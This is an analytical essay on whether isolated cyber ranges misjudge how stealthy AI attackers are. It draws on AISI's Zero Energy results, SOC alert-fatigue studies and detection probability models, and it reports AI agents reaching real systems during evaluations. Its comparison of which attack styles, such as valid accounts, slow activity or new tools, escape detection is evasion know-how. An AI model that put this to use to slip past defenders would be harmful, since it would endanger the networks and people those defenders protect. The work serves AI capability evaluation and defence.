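# Whether isolated cyber ranges overstate or understate the stealth of AI attackers

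## What a cyber range can show about stealth

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for attack and defence exercises or tests. It usually consists of virtual machines, computers that exist only as software on a larger server, which stand in for a company's desktops, servers and firewalls. Security teams have long trained on ranges. More recently, evaluators have used them to test how well AI models can hack. The evaluators place a model on one machine, give it a goal such as copying a protected database, and see how far it gets. Most of these ranges are isolated, meaning they have no internet connection.

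Cyber range results help people judge how dangerous a model is. Part of that danger depends on stealth, because a defender who notices an intruder early can often remove it before it does much harm. An isolated range differs from a real company in ways that could make an attacker look harder or easier to notice, and it is not obvious which error is larger.

Evaluators of AI models began with a simpler test, the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the player scores by finding a string of text hidden on a vulnerable server. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained why the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier AI models, moved on to ranges. Most capture-the-flag challenges run only on Linux, on a handful of machines that can all connect to one another, with few false trails. They also rarely include good defensive monitoring. Ghanem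 said that whether a model can avoid detection by a monitoring system was probably the first thing to check when judging this kind of risk.

### How a defender notices an attack

Companies monitor their networks with both software and people. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on each computer, where it records activity, raises alerts and may block programs. A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects logs from the whole network and applies detection rules, so it can connect a failed login on one machine with a strange file on another. Alerts go to the security operations centre (SOC), the people or AI agents who read them and respond.

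An attacker's action counts as detected only after four steps. A sensor must record it, and a rule or classifier must raise an alert on that record. Someone in the SOC must then read the alert and take it seriously. Finally, the SOC must act in time to limit the damage, perhaps by disabling an account or disconnecting a machine.

Defenses miss attacks at each stage. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026), by two researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai, describes a test network that ran Microsoft's commercial endpoint product, Defender XDR. The researchers had to collect some logs directly from each computer because the computers did not reliably forward those events to Microsoft's central search service. Prinos and Brush also cite an older test by Karantzas and Patsakis of eleven commercial endpoint products, most of which neither blocked nor logged the majority of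 the attacks.

A recorded action may still raise no alert. A 2024 study by Virkud and colleagues found that the detection rules of three vendors covered only about 48% to 55% of the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Whether an action raises an alert also depends on the product. When AISI ran AI agents on a copy of its own cloud systems, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it.

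The biggest limit on detection is often how many alerts analysts can read. In a four-year study of alert logs from working SOCs, which Prinos and Brush also cite, Yang and colleagues found that analysts faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. No team could read that many carefully, and only 0.01% of them, or between 2 and 13 a day, came from true attacks.

Some products can respond to alerts without anyone reading them. By default, Defender XDR investigates and responds to alerts automatically, so an attacker can lose access to a computer before any analyst has looked at the case. This matters for ranges because a range may have endpoint software but no SOC.

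Stealth here means the chance that an attack reaches its goal before a defender notices and acts. It depends on the defender as well as the attacker, so the same intruder may be very stealthy in a firm whose analysts go home at six and much less so in a bank with a night shift.

To illustrate how the stages combine, suppose a network records 90% of an attacker's actions, half of the recorded actions raise an alert, analysts read a fifth of those alerts in time, and they act on half of what they read. Then 4.5% of the attacker's actions lead to a response. If the analysts read no alerts, the figure is zero, and even a clumsy attacker is perfectly stealthy unless the software stops it automatically.

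A range overstates an attacker's stealth if the attacker appears harder to detect there than it would be in a production network, which is a working network with real users, data and business activity. It understates stealth if the attacker appears easier to detect.

### Two biases and four styles of attack

An isolated range can overstate an attacker's stealth because it cuts endpoint security software off from the vendor's cloud service. Many endpoint products query that service about unfamiliar files and addresses, and receive a reputation signal based on what the vendor has seen across all its customers. Sometimes the useful signal is just that nobody has seen the file before. Without these signals, a program that would have raised an alert in a company may run in the range without raising one.

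The lack of real users, by contrast, makes a range understate the attacker's stealth. A production network is full of background activity, such as backups that start at three in the morning, administrators who log in to dozens of servers in a row, and old software that has triggered a detection rule every day for years. An analyst has to pick the intruder out of all this. In a range with no staff and no business to run, nearly every login and alert comes from the attacker, so a defender can treat each alert as real.

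How much each bias matters ought to depend on what the attacker does. Four styles of attack cover most of the ground, though a real intrusion often mixes them:

- Newly written tools: the attacker writes a program to copy files out of the network, and no computer anywhere has run that program before.
- Scanning and password guessing: the attacker probes every machine for open services, or tries a common password on every account in the company.
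- Use of valid accounts and installed administration tools: the attacker logs in with a payroll clerk's stolen password and moves around with the remote-access software that the IT department uses.
- Slow activity spread over time: the attacker opens a few documents a day for two months.

A security vendor's cloud service should help most against a program nobody has seen before, and little against an attacker using a valid password. Background activity should best hide an attacker whose actions resemble ordinary work. The evidence for these expectations varies considerably in quality.

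### The Zero Energy range

A cyber range can test hacking ability well and still reveal almost nothing about stealth, as AISI's hardest range to date shows. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports how three OpenAI models performed on that range.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest public description outside AISI's own report. The network has three "forests", or self-contained groups of accounts and computers under Microsoft's Active Directory system, with one each for the corporate side, management and research. Its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated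 workstation for the most powerful administrator accounts, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection.

SpecterOps' *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations* advertises ranges with known completion paths, and AISI's earlier ranges also had a weak route for the model to find. Zero Energy had no planted route. The models started on an attacker's machine with access to the network but no login for it. Their goal was to obtain the stored, scrambled password for the research forest's built-in Administrator account, which would give them control of the forest's Windows systems.

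| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had spent five months on the range and expected it to last much longer. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

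This is a strong result about capability, although AISI attaches several caveats. It had switched off the models' safeguards. It had also turned off a family of Windows protections, including one that shields stored credentials, because they worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. The systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's configuration let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. That mistake is also somewhat relevant to stealth, since a break-in at the edge of a company's network would leave its own records.

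Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection but no SOC, and no human or AI responded to incidents. The software could perhaps record an action, raise an alert on it and even block it, but nobody was there to read the alert. A model that set off an alarm every minute would have scored the same solve as one that set off none, provided the software let both continue. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also concludes that the test gives no information about whether a model could avoid detection on a live network.

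Evading automatic blocking is the only part of stealth that the solve rate measures. In all 23 completed runs, the Astra models either got past whatever blocking there was or never triggered it. That result is less impressive if the endpoint protection could not reach its vendor's cloud. Thesis9 reports that internet access was off throughout. If that applied to the defended computers as well as the attacker's, the software had to judge each new program, including tools the models made, without reputation signals. A connected product might have stopped some of those runs or none of them, and the solve rate cannot show which.

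The test's headline figures are solves, hours, tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and dollars. A count of alerts per run would also be useful, even without a security operations center (SOC), because it would let evaluators compare how noisy the models are. Run time is informative because it limits how long a SOC would have to respond. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so a SOC would have had up to that long to respond after the first alert.

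The simulated company also differed from most real ones in ways that would matter if somebody were reading the alerts. It had no cloud identity provider, the outside service that staff at most organisations now use to log in, so defenders had one less place to notice a stolen password. AISI itself calls a network entirely on the company's own premises unusual today. Zero Energy also had no real users and none of the forgotten accounts and ageing systems that build up in old networks, so an analyst watching it would have seen unusually little background activity.

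The same is true of The Last Ones, an earlier AISI range that simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the range groups 32 steps into 9 milestones and gives a model credit for each milestone it reaches. The credit is the same whether the attack is quiet or loud. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI said after an April 2026 test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that its ranges were easier targets than real networks, in part because they lacked active defenders and defensive tooling. Zero Energy added some of the tooling but still had no defenders.

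The thresholds that companies set for themselves also don't require a model to go unnoticed. Under OpenAI's framework, a model counts as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) likewise describes Zero Energy as a test of whether a model can discover and exploit an attack path by itself.

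Irregular scores evasion separately from other attack skills, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives evidence that one model can be better than another at attacking without being much better at evading detection. On short single-skill tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in both vulnerability research and exploitation and network attack simulation, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 85% and 94%. In evasion, Astra averaged 52% and Sol 51%. The two models differed far more on Zero Energy, where one solved every completed run and the other solved none. Small tasks are a limited guide to a long intrusion, and evasion scores depend on the defences in the test, but these results are a good reason not to infer stealth from a solve rate.

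### Why ranges are isolated

Isolation is not the reason Zero Energy lacked a SOC. Evaluators can put human or AI defenders inside a range with no internet connection, though it takes effort. If typical runs were close to the medians, somebody would have had to watch about 650 hours of attacks to cover the 23 solves. Isolation does remove the vendor's cloud, and evaluators have practical reasons to accept that loss.

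Connecting a cyber range to a commercial product takes time and work. Prinos and Brush did it with eight machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud and an automated attacker. An experiment could take up to four hours, and a failed one wasted that time and left changes in the cloud service that somebody had to undo. They wrote seven automatic checks to avoid starting runs that were bound to fail.

A connected product also makes it hard to repeat a test under the same conditions. In Prinos and Brush's early trials, alerts from previous runs piled up in Defender XDR until it rated the lab's machines as high-risk. Its automatic response then locked accounts, isolated computers and stopped the attacker's actions, and several runs in a row produced almost no data. The researchers had to clear the old alerts and reset the risk scores after each experiment, and one of the steps still required someone to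 click through Microsoft's web portal. The product's automatic behaviour also varied during the evaluation. An isolated range has no outside service that stores alerts from earlier attacks, so evaluators can restore its machines to a saved state and run the next model against the same defences.

The most pressing reason to isolate a range is containment. A range holds vulnerable software and an attacker whose task is to break out of one machine and into others. Ghanem said that running virtual machines on AISI's own servers let the team deploy unpatched software fairly safely. The concern became much more concrete in the summer of 2026, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In AISI's own case, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10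 of 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report*.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, begun to monitor evaluations in real time and reassessed how it designs them. That monitoring protects the outside world from the agents, but it does not replace a SOC inside the simulated company. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and National Security Agency led voluntary guidance that urges AI developers to harden their test environments.

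Evaluators could in principle let the endpoint software reach its vendor while denying the attacker any route out. But a capable model might find and use any such opening, and after the summer of 2026 evaluators have less reason to take that risk.

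## A simple model of the two biases

The two biases pull in opposite directions, and some simple arithmetic shows what decides which is larger. Consider a single step of an attack, such as running a program or logging in to a server. Three probabilities determine whether the defender catches it:

- *l* is the chance that local rules raise an alert. Local rules work without any outside service. A SIEM rule that counts failed logins is one example.
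- *g*, for "global", is the chance that reputation signals raise an alert.
- *r* is the chance that someone in the SOC reads the alert and acts on it in time.

An isolated range has no reputation signals, so the chance of detection there is

*l* × *r*(range).

In production, either source can raise the alert. If the two sources are independent, both miss the step with probability (1 − *l*)(1 − *g*), so the chance of detection is

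[1 − (1 − *l*)(1 − *g*)] × *r*(production).

*The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) uses the same expression, expanded to p + q − pq, for the chance of an alert on a machine where either an attacker or a false alarm could cause one.

The range overstates stealth if the first product is smaller than the second. Rearranging the inequality gives the condition

*r*(production) / *r*(range) > *l* / [1 − (1 − *l*)(1 − *g*)].

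The left side compares how well the two SOCs handle the alerts they get. The right side is the share of production alerts that local rules would have raised without the vendor's cloud. If that share is a quarter, the range overstates stealth as long as the production SOC is more than a quarter as good at handling alerts as the range's defenders.

If reputation signals add nothing, the right side equals 1, and the range understates stealth whenever the production SOC reads a smaller share of its alerts than the range's SOC does. The range can never understate stealth if both SOCs read the same share, because production has every alert the range has and perhaps more. The formula is useful only for ranges with a defender, and Zero Energy had none.

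### Why a production SOC reads fewer of its alerts

A defender in a range usually has an easy job. According to *PHASE* (2025), realistic traffic is a priority in only about 8% of surveyed cyber ranges. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), which tested AI attackers against AI defenders, started a dedicated defender in each range 30 minutes before the attacker. Few companies have an analyst who is in place just before an intrusion begins and has no other duties.

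The classic explanation of why false alarms do so much damage comes from Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so only 20 records in a million come from an attacker. Let *d* be the chance that one of these records sets off an alarm, and *f* the chance that a harmless record does. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are true is

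0.00002 × *d* / (0.00002 × *d* + 0.99998 × *f*).

If the detector catches every attack record and flags only one harmless record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are true. If it catches 70% of the attack records, that share falls to 58%. Improving *d* helps little, because harmless records outnumber the others 50,000 to one. At a site with two intrusions and 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms are true, and Axelsson thought that at that rate nobody would care when the alarm went off. He had no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

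A quiet range has few harmless records to set off false alarms, so *r* should be higher there. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, concluded that Axelsson's argument still holds. The argument matters particularly for attackers who use tools already on the network. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes classifiers that detect malicious commands. They produced far more false positives than the researchers expected, which the researchers traced to the base rate.

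Analysts may cope with false alarms better than Axelsson feared, provided they have time. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 volunteers judged alarms about people who seemed to log in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. Half the alarms were false for the first group, and 86% were false for the second. The second group took about 40% longer and judged many more false alarms to be real, so its median precision was 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the first group. But both groups caught a median of about 85% of the true alarms. The participants could work through every alarm, which staff in a busy SOC often cannot. *r* may therefore fall mainly because analysts run out of time, and less because they misjudge the alarms they read.

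The second group needed 21 seconds per alarm on average. At that speed, nine people reading for eight hours without a break would get through about 12,000 alerts. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied a nine-person SOC that received at least twice that many alerts a day. About half of them were "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly matched activity that had an innocent business explanation. Better rules would not remove many of those, because the rules were already working as intended.

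Most organisations have far fewer alerts. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of SOCs, uses a source that gives a median of roughly 100 a day and a figure near 1,000 for the largest environments. Other reports give figures well above 10,000. A firm with 100 alerts a day and two competent analysts could have an *r* close to that of a range.

When there are too many alerts, a sensible SOC reads the most suspicious ones first. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, assumed that analysts work down a ranked list until their time runs out. They scored each alert by its severity, its rarity, how many other alerts occurred nearby in time, how many different rules those alerts came from, and whether it recurred at regular intervals. Across eight datasets, a randomly chosen true alert outranked a randomly chosen false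 one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% when they ranked by severity alone. So *r* can be much higher for attack alerts than for the average alert if the SOC ranks well.

Even a well-ranked alert can be dropped if it arrives late in the day, after earlier alerts have filled the queue. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, replayed old attack data through a detector capped at ten alerts. The detector flagged two parts of an attack, but both were dropped because the queue was already full. Raising the cap recovered them. On another dataset, a cap of ten preserved both attacks and a cap of five lost both, so the result depends heavily on capacity.

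### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. They assume that the defenders handle 90% of alerts in time in the range and 30% in production.

| One attack step | *l* | *g* | Detection in range | Detection in production | Effect of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a newly written tool | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.19 | Overstates stealth |
| Logging in with a valid account | 0.2 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.06 | Understates stealth |
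| Scanning | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.27 | Understates stealth |

For the new tool, local rules and reputation signals together raise an alert with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64. Production therefore has more than six times as many alerts for the tool as the range. Its SOC reads only a third as large a share of them, but detection is still more than twice as likely in production. The valid account triggers no extra alerts in production, so the range makes detection look three times as likely as it is. The range overstates detection of a single scanning step by almost as much, because local rules already catch nearly everything that reputation signals would.

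The result for the new tool would reverse if the production SOC handled less than about 14% of its alerts in time. The result for the valid account is also fairly robust. A cloud service might flag a payroll clerk's login because it came from an address with a bad reputation, but the range would overstate stealth only if *g* exceeded 0.5.

### Attacks with many steps

Attackers usually scan a network more than once, and each scan gives the defender another chance to detect them. If the chance of detection at each step is *p* and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one detection in ten steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. For scanning, this is about 1.00 in the range and 0.96 in production, so a large bias at each step almost disappears over ten steps.

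However, the steps are unlikely to be independent. If a SOC is short of staff one night, it is short for all ten scans, and an analyst who has learned to ignore a scanning rule will probably ignore it every time. In the extreme case, the SOC reads either all its alerts or none. Ten scans then almost certainly raise an alert, but the chance of detection is about 0.30 in production, compared with 0.90 in the range, so the bias is as large as it was for one step.

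An experiment with student analysts suggests that the truth can be close to this extreme. In *SAIBERSOC* (2020), 63 small groups of master's students watched alerts from recorded university traffic, into which the researchers had inserted two attacks. The first attack raised a single high-priority alert and the second raised at least four. With the default detection rules, 28% of groups reported the first attack and 31% reported the second. If each alert had independently given a group a 28% chance of reporting the attack, four alerts would have led about 73% of groups to report the second one.

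The researchers reduced the number of alerts for some groups by switching off rules about policy violations, such as the use of chat programs. Reports of the one-alert attack rose to 55%, while reports of the louder attack rose only to 39%, an increase that could easily be due to chance. In this experiment, removing irrelevant alerts mainly helped the analysts find the attack that was easy to miss. The analysts were students who knew to expect at least one attack, so the percentages may not apply to professionals.

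Real attacks can also produce many alerts but only a few chances to detect the attacker. Yang and colleagues counted about 1,100 network alerts related to an intruder's takeover of a database server in November 2021. Of these, 1,069 came from the same kind of attempt to log in to websites. An analyst who had muted the rule for those attempts would have missed nearly all the alerts.

Dependence between steps can reverse the result for newly written tools. Suppose the attacker runs ten different new programs, each with its own 10% chance of triggering a local rule, and the SOC again reads everything or nothing. The probability of detection is now 0.59 in the range and 0.30 in production, because ten chances to trigger a local rule make detection much less dependent on the cloud. If the attacker instead runs one program ten times, a rule that misses it once will probably miss it again, so the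 single-step figures of 0.09 and 0.19 are better estimates.

### Blocking without a reader

The model has so far assumed that every detection needs a reader. Endpoint software may block a program with a bad or missing reputation by itself. If it does, the production chance of catching the new tool becomes

*g* + (1 − *g*) × *l* × *r*(production) = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 0.61.

The range's figure remains 0.09, so automatic blocking increases the difference from twofold to nearly sevenfold. It also restores the original result for ten different new programs, because the software would almost certainly block at least one.

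Local rules can also trigger automatic blocking, and this works in a range as well as in a company. Since 2020, the SOC that Yang and colleagues studied has used a router that blocks the addresses behind some alerts without an analyst. If a similar system blocked every scan that local rules flagged, the chance of detection would be at least 0.90 in both settings, and the range's estimate for scanning would be nearly right.

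When software acts on alerts by default, human review can also reduce detection. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) simulates a system that acts on every alert unless an analyst reviews and dismisses it. With almost no review, the system catches 97.1% of attacks and acts on 12.6% of harmless cases. If analysts review everything, those figures fall to 88.5% and 0.7%. Detection falls because the simulation assumes that analysts wrongly dismiss a tenth of true alerts. A SOC too busy to review alerts would then detect slightly more attacks than one that reviews them all, but it would also cause many needless interruptions.

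### Slow activity

An attacker who opens a few documents a day for two months doesn't fit the formula well, because *l* and *r* both depend on time. Many rules add up the alerts about a user or computer over a fixed period. Uetz and colleagues found published rules that use 24 hours, 7 days or 30 days. These rules rely on an attack causing many alerts close together, so spacing out the activity makes them less effective.

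In a quiet range, a few odd events may stand out because there is little else to see. In production, thousands of harmless events separate them. This suggests that a range understates the stealth of slow attackers. But a slow attack also gives the SOC two months to respond instead of an afternoon. The outcome depends on how long the company keeps its logs and whether anyone searches the older ones. If it deletes them after 30 days, an analyst who becomes suspicious in the eighth week cannot see how the intrusion began. A company that keeps a longer history has an advantage, since one of the rules that Uetz and colleagues collected looks for things nobody on the network has seen in six months.

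Most range tests are too short to settle this. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy lasted less than a day, so even a 24-hour counting rule would have covered all of it.

### Where the model is weak

Local rules and reputation signals may not be independent. An unusual program might trigger both, or a program that resembles ordinary software might get past both. *Defense in Depth* (2019) handles this by multiplying the chance that two defences both fail by a "dependence factor", which is above 1 if they tend to fail together. For the new tool, this correction is small, and dependence between steps matters much more. Whatever the dependence between the two sources, the chance that at least one raises an alert must lie between 0.6 and 0.7, so detection in production lies between 0.18 and 0.21. Both figures are about twice the 0.09 in the cyber range.

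A more serious problem is that *l* may differ between the range and production. Companies adjust their rules to suppress false alarms, and each adjustment can hide some attacks. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a large public collection of detection rules. The maintainers added exceptions 5.4 times as often as they withdrew them, and an estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force after three years. A range that uses these rules includes the public exceptions, but it lacks the backup systems and old payroll programs whose false alarms would lead defenders to add more. If *l* for a valid account were 0.2 in the range and 0.1 in production, detection would be 0.18 in the range and 0.03 in production, which doubles the bias.

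That calculation may exaggerate the effect, because a SOC suppresses alerts so that it can read more of those that remain. A fall in *l* should therefore bring some rise in *r*. SOCs also set detection thresholds according to how many alerts they can handle. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) set thresholds on three test environments to allow ten false positives a day, then applied them unchanged to seven others. Most detectors averaged 8.7 to 9.4 false positives a day, but the tuned ones exceeded ten in two to four of the seven environments, so a threshold that suits one network may overload the SOC on another.

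The difference could be much larger if evaluators set the threshold in a nearly empty range. One common method is to record harmless activity for a while and set the threshold at the highest suspicion score in the recording. Moon and colleagues explain that if the recording contains N harmless items and later activity is similar, each new harmless item has a 1 in N + 1 chance of exceeding the threshold. When they used only a small part of one day's harmless data, the median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464. A detector tuned on a quiet range could therefore raise too many false alarms for any company to run it at that setting.

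Reputation signals can affect *r* as well as *g*. *From Hype to ROI* includes automated reputation lookups in the sorting that happens before an analyst sees an alert. These lookups can save time because a file that has run safely on millions of computers is probably harmless. If evaluators added realistic background activity to an isolated range, their defenders would face the false alarms of a production network without one of the tools that production defenders use to dismiss them. *r* might then be lower in the range than in production, which would make the range overstate stealth for every style of attack.

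Attackers also adapt. In *The Price of Pessimism*, an attacker does better the more it knows about the defender, including the point at which the defender will act. An AI agent whose new program gets blocked might switch to a stolen password, which moves it from the first row of the worked example to the second. The isolated range would show neither the block nor the switch. The calculated 0.61 is therefore the chance of stopping that program, and the intrusion might continue unless someone investigates the block.

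### What the model predicts

The probabilities are guesses, but the predicted direction of the bias can hold over a wide range of values. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, defend this use of probability in security because the defender doesn't know what an attacker will do or when, even though the attacker acts deliberately. They argue that a rough model can show which of two designs is better even if nobody can estimate either one's failure rate accurately. They also warn that claims of independence between defences are rarely correct.

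The predictions below apply to an isolated range with an attentive SOC and little background activity. Tests that disconnect endpoint software from the cloud, add harmless activity or send attackers into working networks could disprove the predictions.

| Attack style | Predicted effect of the range | Evidence against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Newly written tools | Overstates stealth, especially if production software blocks unfamiliar programs automatically | Endpoint software catches nearly as many new programs without its cloud service |
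| Scanning and password guessing | Understates stealth if production analysts ignore these alerts; has little effect if software blocks the source or analysts read even a modest share of the alerts independently | Busy production SOCs routinely miss long, noisy scans even though they read some of the alerts and block the sources |
| Valid accounts and installed administration tools | Understates stealth | Realistic background activity barely reduces detection, or reputation signals flag most of these logins |
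| Slow activity spread over time | Probably understates stealth, less so if the company keeps long logs and searches them | Production SOCs find slow intruders as often as range defenders do, even with short logs |

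## What detection loses without the vendor's cloud

An isolated range overstates the stealth of a newly written tool only if the vendor's cloud would have helped catch it. That depends on what a cloud service can detect about a program nobody has seen before, and on how the company has configured its software to handle unknown programs.

### What happens when an unknown program runs

Microsoft Defender Antivirus, which comes with Windows, first checks a program on the computer itself by looking for patterns from known malware, applying small machine-learning models and watching what the program does. If the result is unclear, according to Microsoft's documentation, Defender sends a description of the file to Microsoft's cloud. The description includes hashes (short fingerprints calculated from the file's contents) and the signer, whose digital certificate identifies the file's source. It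 can also include the web address the file came from and the program that launched it. The cloud compares this description with data from many other computers, often within milliseconds. Defender sometimes lets the file open before the answer arrives and sometimes keeps it closed until then.

When the description is not enough, Defender can lock the file and upload a copy for the cloud to analyse more thoroughly, according to Microsoft's *Turn on block at first sight*. *Block at first sight*, part of a Packt handbook on Defender, says the lock lasts up to one minute. If the cloud finds the file malicious within that time, Defender blocks it.

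Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes a case from October 2017, when a user in St Petersburg downloaded newly released ransomware disguised as a Flash update. Defender's local scan rated the file suspicious. Several cloud models did too, but none classified it with enough confidence to block it on its description alone. Defender locked the file and uploaded it, and the cloud processed it within a few seconds.

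Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017) says that Defender needs the cloud only in "relatively rare cases". That seems plausible for ordinary files, but a new attack tool is much more likely than most files to need it.

Administrators can also turn on a rule that blocks a program unless it is common enough, old enough or on a list of trusted programs. Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction FAQ* says the company's cloud sets these criteria using data gathered around the world. Customers can exempt particular programs, but they can't change the criteria.

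Microsoft's pages don't show how the cloud weighs these signals, but Google has published a much fuller account of a similar system. *CAMP* (Rajab, Ballard and colleagues, 2013) describes how the Chrome browser checked the Windows programs that people downloaded. The evaluation covered six months in 2012, when the system protected about 200 million users. Chrome accepted about 70% of downloads without contacting the server, often because the website or signer was on a local list of trusted ones. For the rest, it sent the server the file's hash, size and signature, along with the web and network addresses behind the download, but never the file itself.

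The server kept counts for each of these features over periods from one day to about three months, and recorded when it first and last saw each one. In an example from the paper, it had received 1,208 requests in one day about downloads from one network address and had judged 1,183 of them malicious. A new file from that address would therefore look suspicious even if nobody had seen it before.

The server returned "benign", "malicious" or "unknown", with a median delay of 127 milliseconds. A file was unknown if Google had never analysed it, it had no trusted signature, and neither the file nor its download site was popular. Chrome warned the user about unknown files as well as malicious ones. In June 2012 the server caught about 70% of the malicious downloads it assessed. It usually wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless ones. Both figures were calculated by taking the verdicts of Google's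 own malware analysis system as correct.

Isolation removes every check that follows the local one. The endpoint software in a range still has its malware patterns, local models and monitoring of each program's behavior, and the SIEM still has its rules. But the patterns no longer get updates. The software cannot look up whether a signer has a bad history, how many other computers have run a file, or when the file was first seen, and it cannot upload the file for analysis. Microsoft's rule on prevalence and age also stops working, because it relies on the cloud to make decisions.

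### The same products with and without the internet

AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) gives the most direct measurement of this loss. AV-Comparatives, a laboratory that tests security software, had 20 consumer products scan 10,000 malicious files in March 2026, both offline and online. On average, the products detected 91.2% of the files offline and 96.8% online. The differences between products were much larger than that average suggests:

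| Product | Detected offline | Detected online | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% | 54 |
| Quick Heal | 70.4% | 88.3% | 16 |
| Sophos | 85.5% | 96.8% | 19 |
| McAfee | 86.1% | 99.2% | 14 |
| Microsoft | 89.2% | 98.1% | 3 |
| Kaspersky | 92.1% | 97.8% | 2 |
| ESET | 96.4% | 96.7% | 16 |
| Bitdefender | 97.6% | 97.6% | 4 |
| Average of all 20 | 91.2% | 96.8% | 14 |

The median product gained only 2.4 percentage points of detection from the cloud, and five products gained nothing. An evaluator who installs Bitdefender in an isolated range may therefore lose much less detection than one who installs Panda. The loss looks more serious when counted in missed files. Microsoft's product missed about 1,080 files offline and 190 online, while McAfee's missed about 1,390 offline and 80 online.

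Averaged over all 20 products, the cloud removed nearly two-thirds of the misses. In the earlier model, *g* was about 0.6, as the worked example guessed for a new tool. But *l*, the local detection rate, was about 0.9, while the worked example assumed 0.1. When local detection is that good, the cloud can add only a little to the total.

A tool that an AI model writes during an attack would probably be much harder for local software to detect than the malware in this test. AV-Comparatives chose malware that was common on real computers and stopped collecting it about a month before the test, so vendors had time to add it to both their local patterns and their cloud databases. For a new tool, both *l* and *g* could be lower than in this test, and the results don't show which would fall further.

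The test may also exaggerate the loss. AV-Comparatives ran the files that a product had missed in every scan to see whether it would stop them, but only with the internet connected. In the end, the products prevented or reversed the damage from 99.79% of the test files. Some of the protection after a file was run came from watching what programs did, which can also work offline. A product in an isolated range may therefore stop many programs that its offline scan missed, though nobody measured how many.

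The 2012 data on CAMP better show how local software handles fresh malware. Over two weeks, Rajab and colleagues took about 8,400 files that CAMP had labelled malicious and scanned them the same day with four commercial antivirus engines. The engines had no network access, but the researchers updated their malware patterns every two hours. The best engine flagged only 25% of the files, and all four together flagged fewer than 40%. CAMP may have mislabelled some harmless files, but its false alarm rate was low, so this probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

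These figures give a rough estimate of local software's share of total detection. Suppose the reputation server catches 70% of malicious downloads, and the best local engine catches a quarter of those. If the engine catches none of the other 30%, it catches a quarter of all the downloads that either one detects. If it catches all of them, its share is just under half. By the earlier condition, the range would overstate stealth if the production SOC were at least half as good at handling alerts as the range's defenders, and perhaps if it were only a little more than a quarter as good. The two rates come from different samples, and both concern files that people downloaded in 2012, so the estimate shows only the approximate size of the share.

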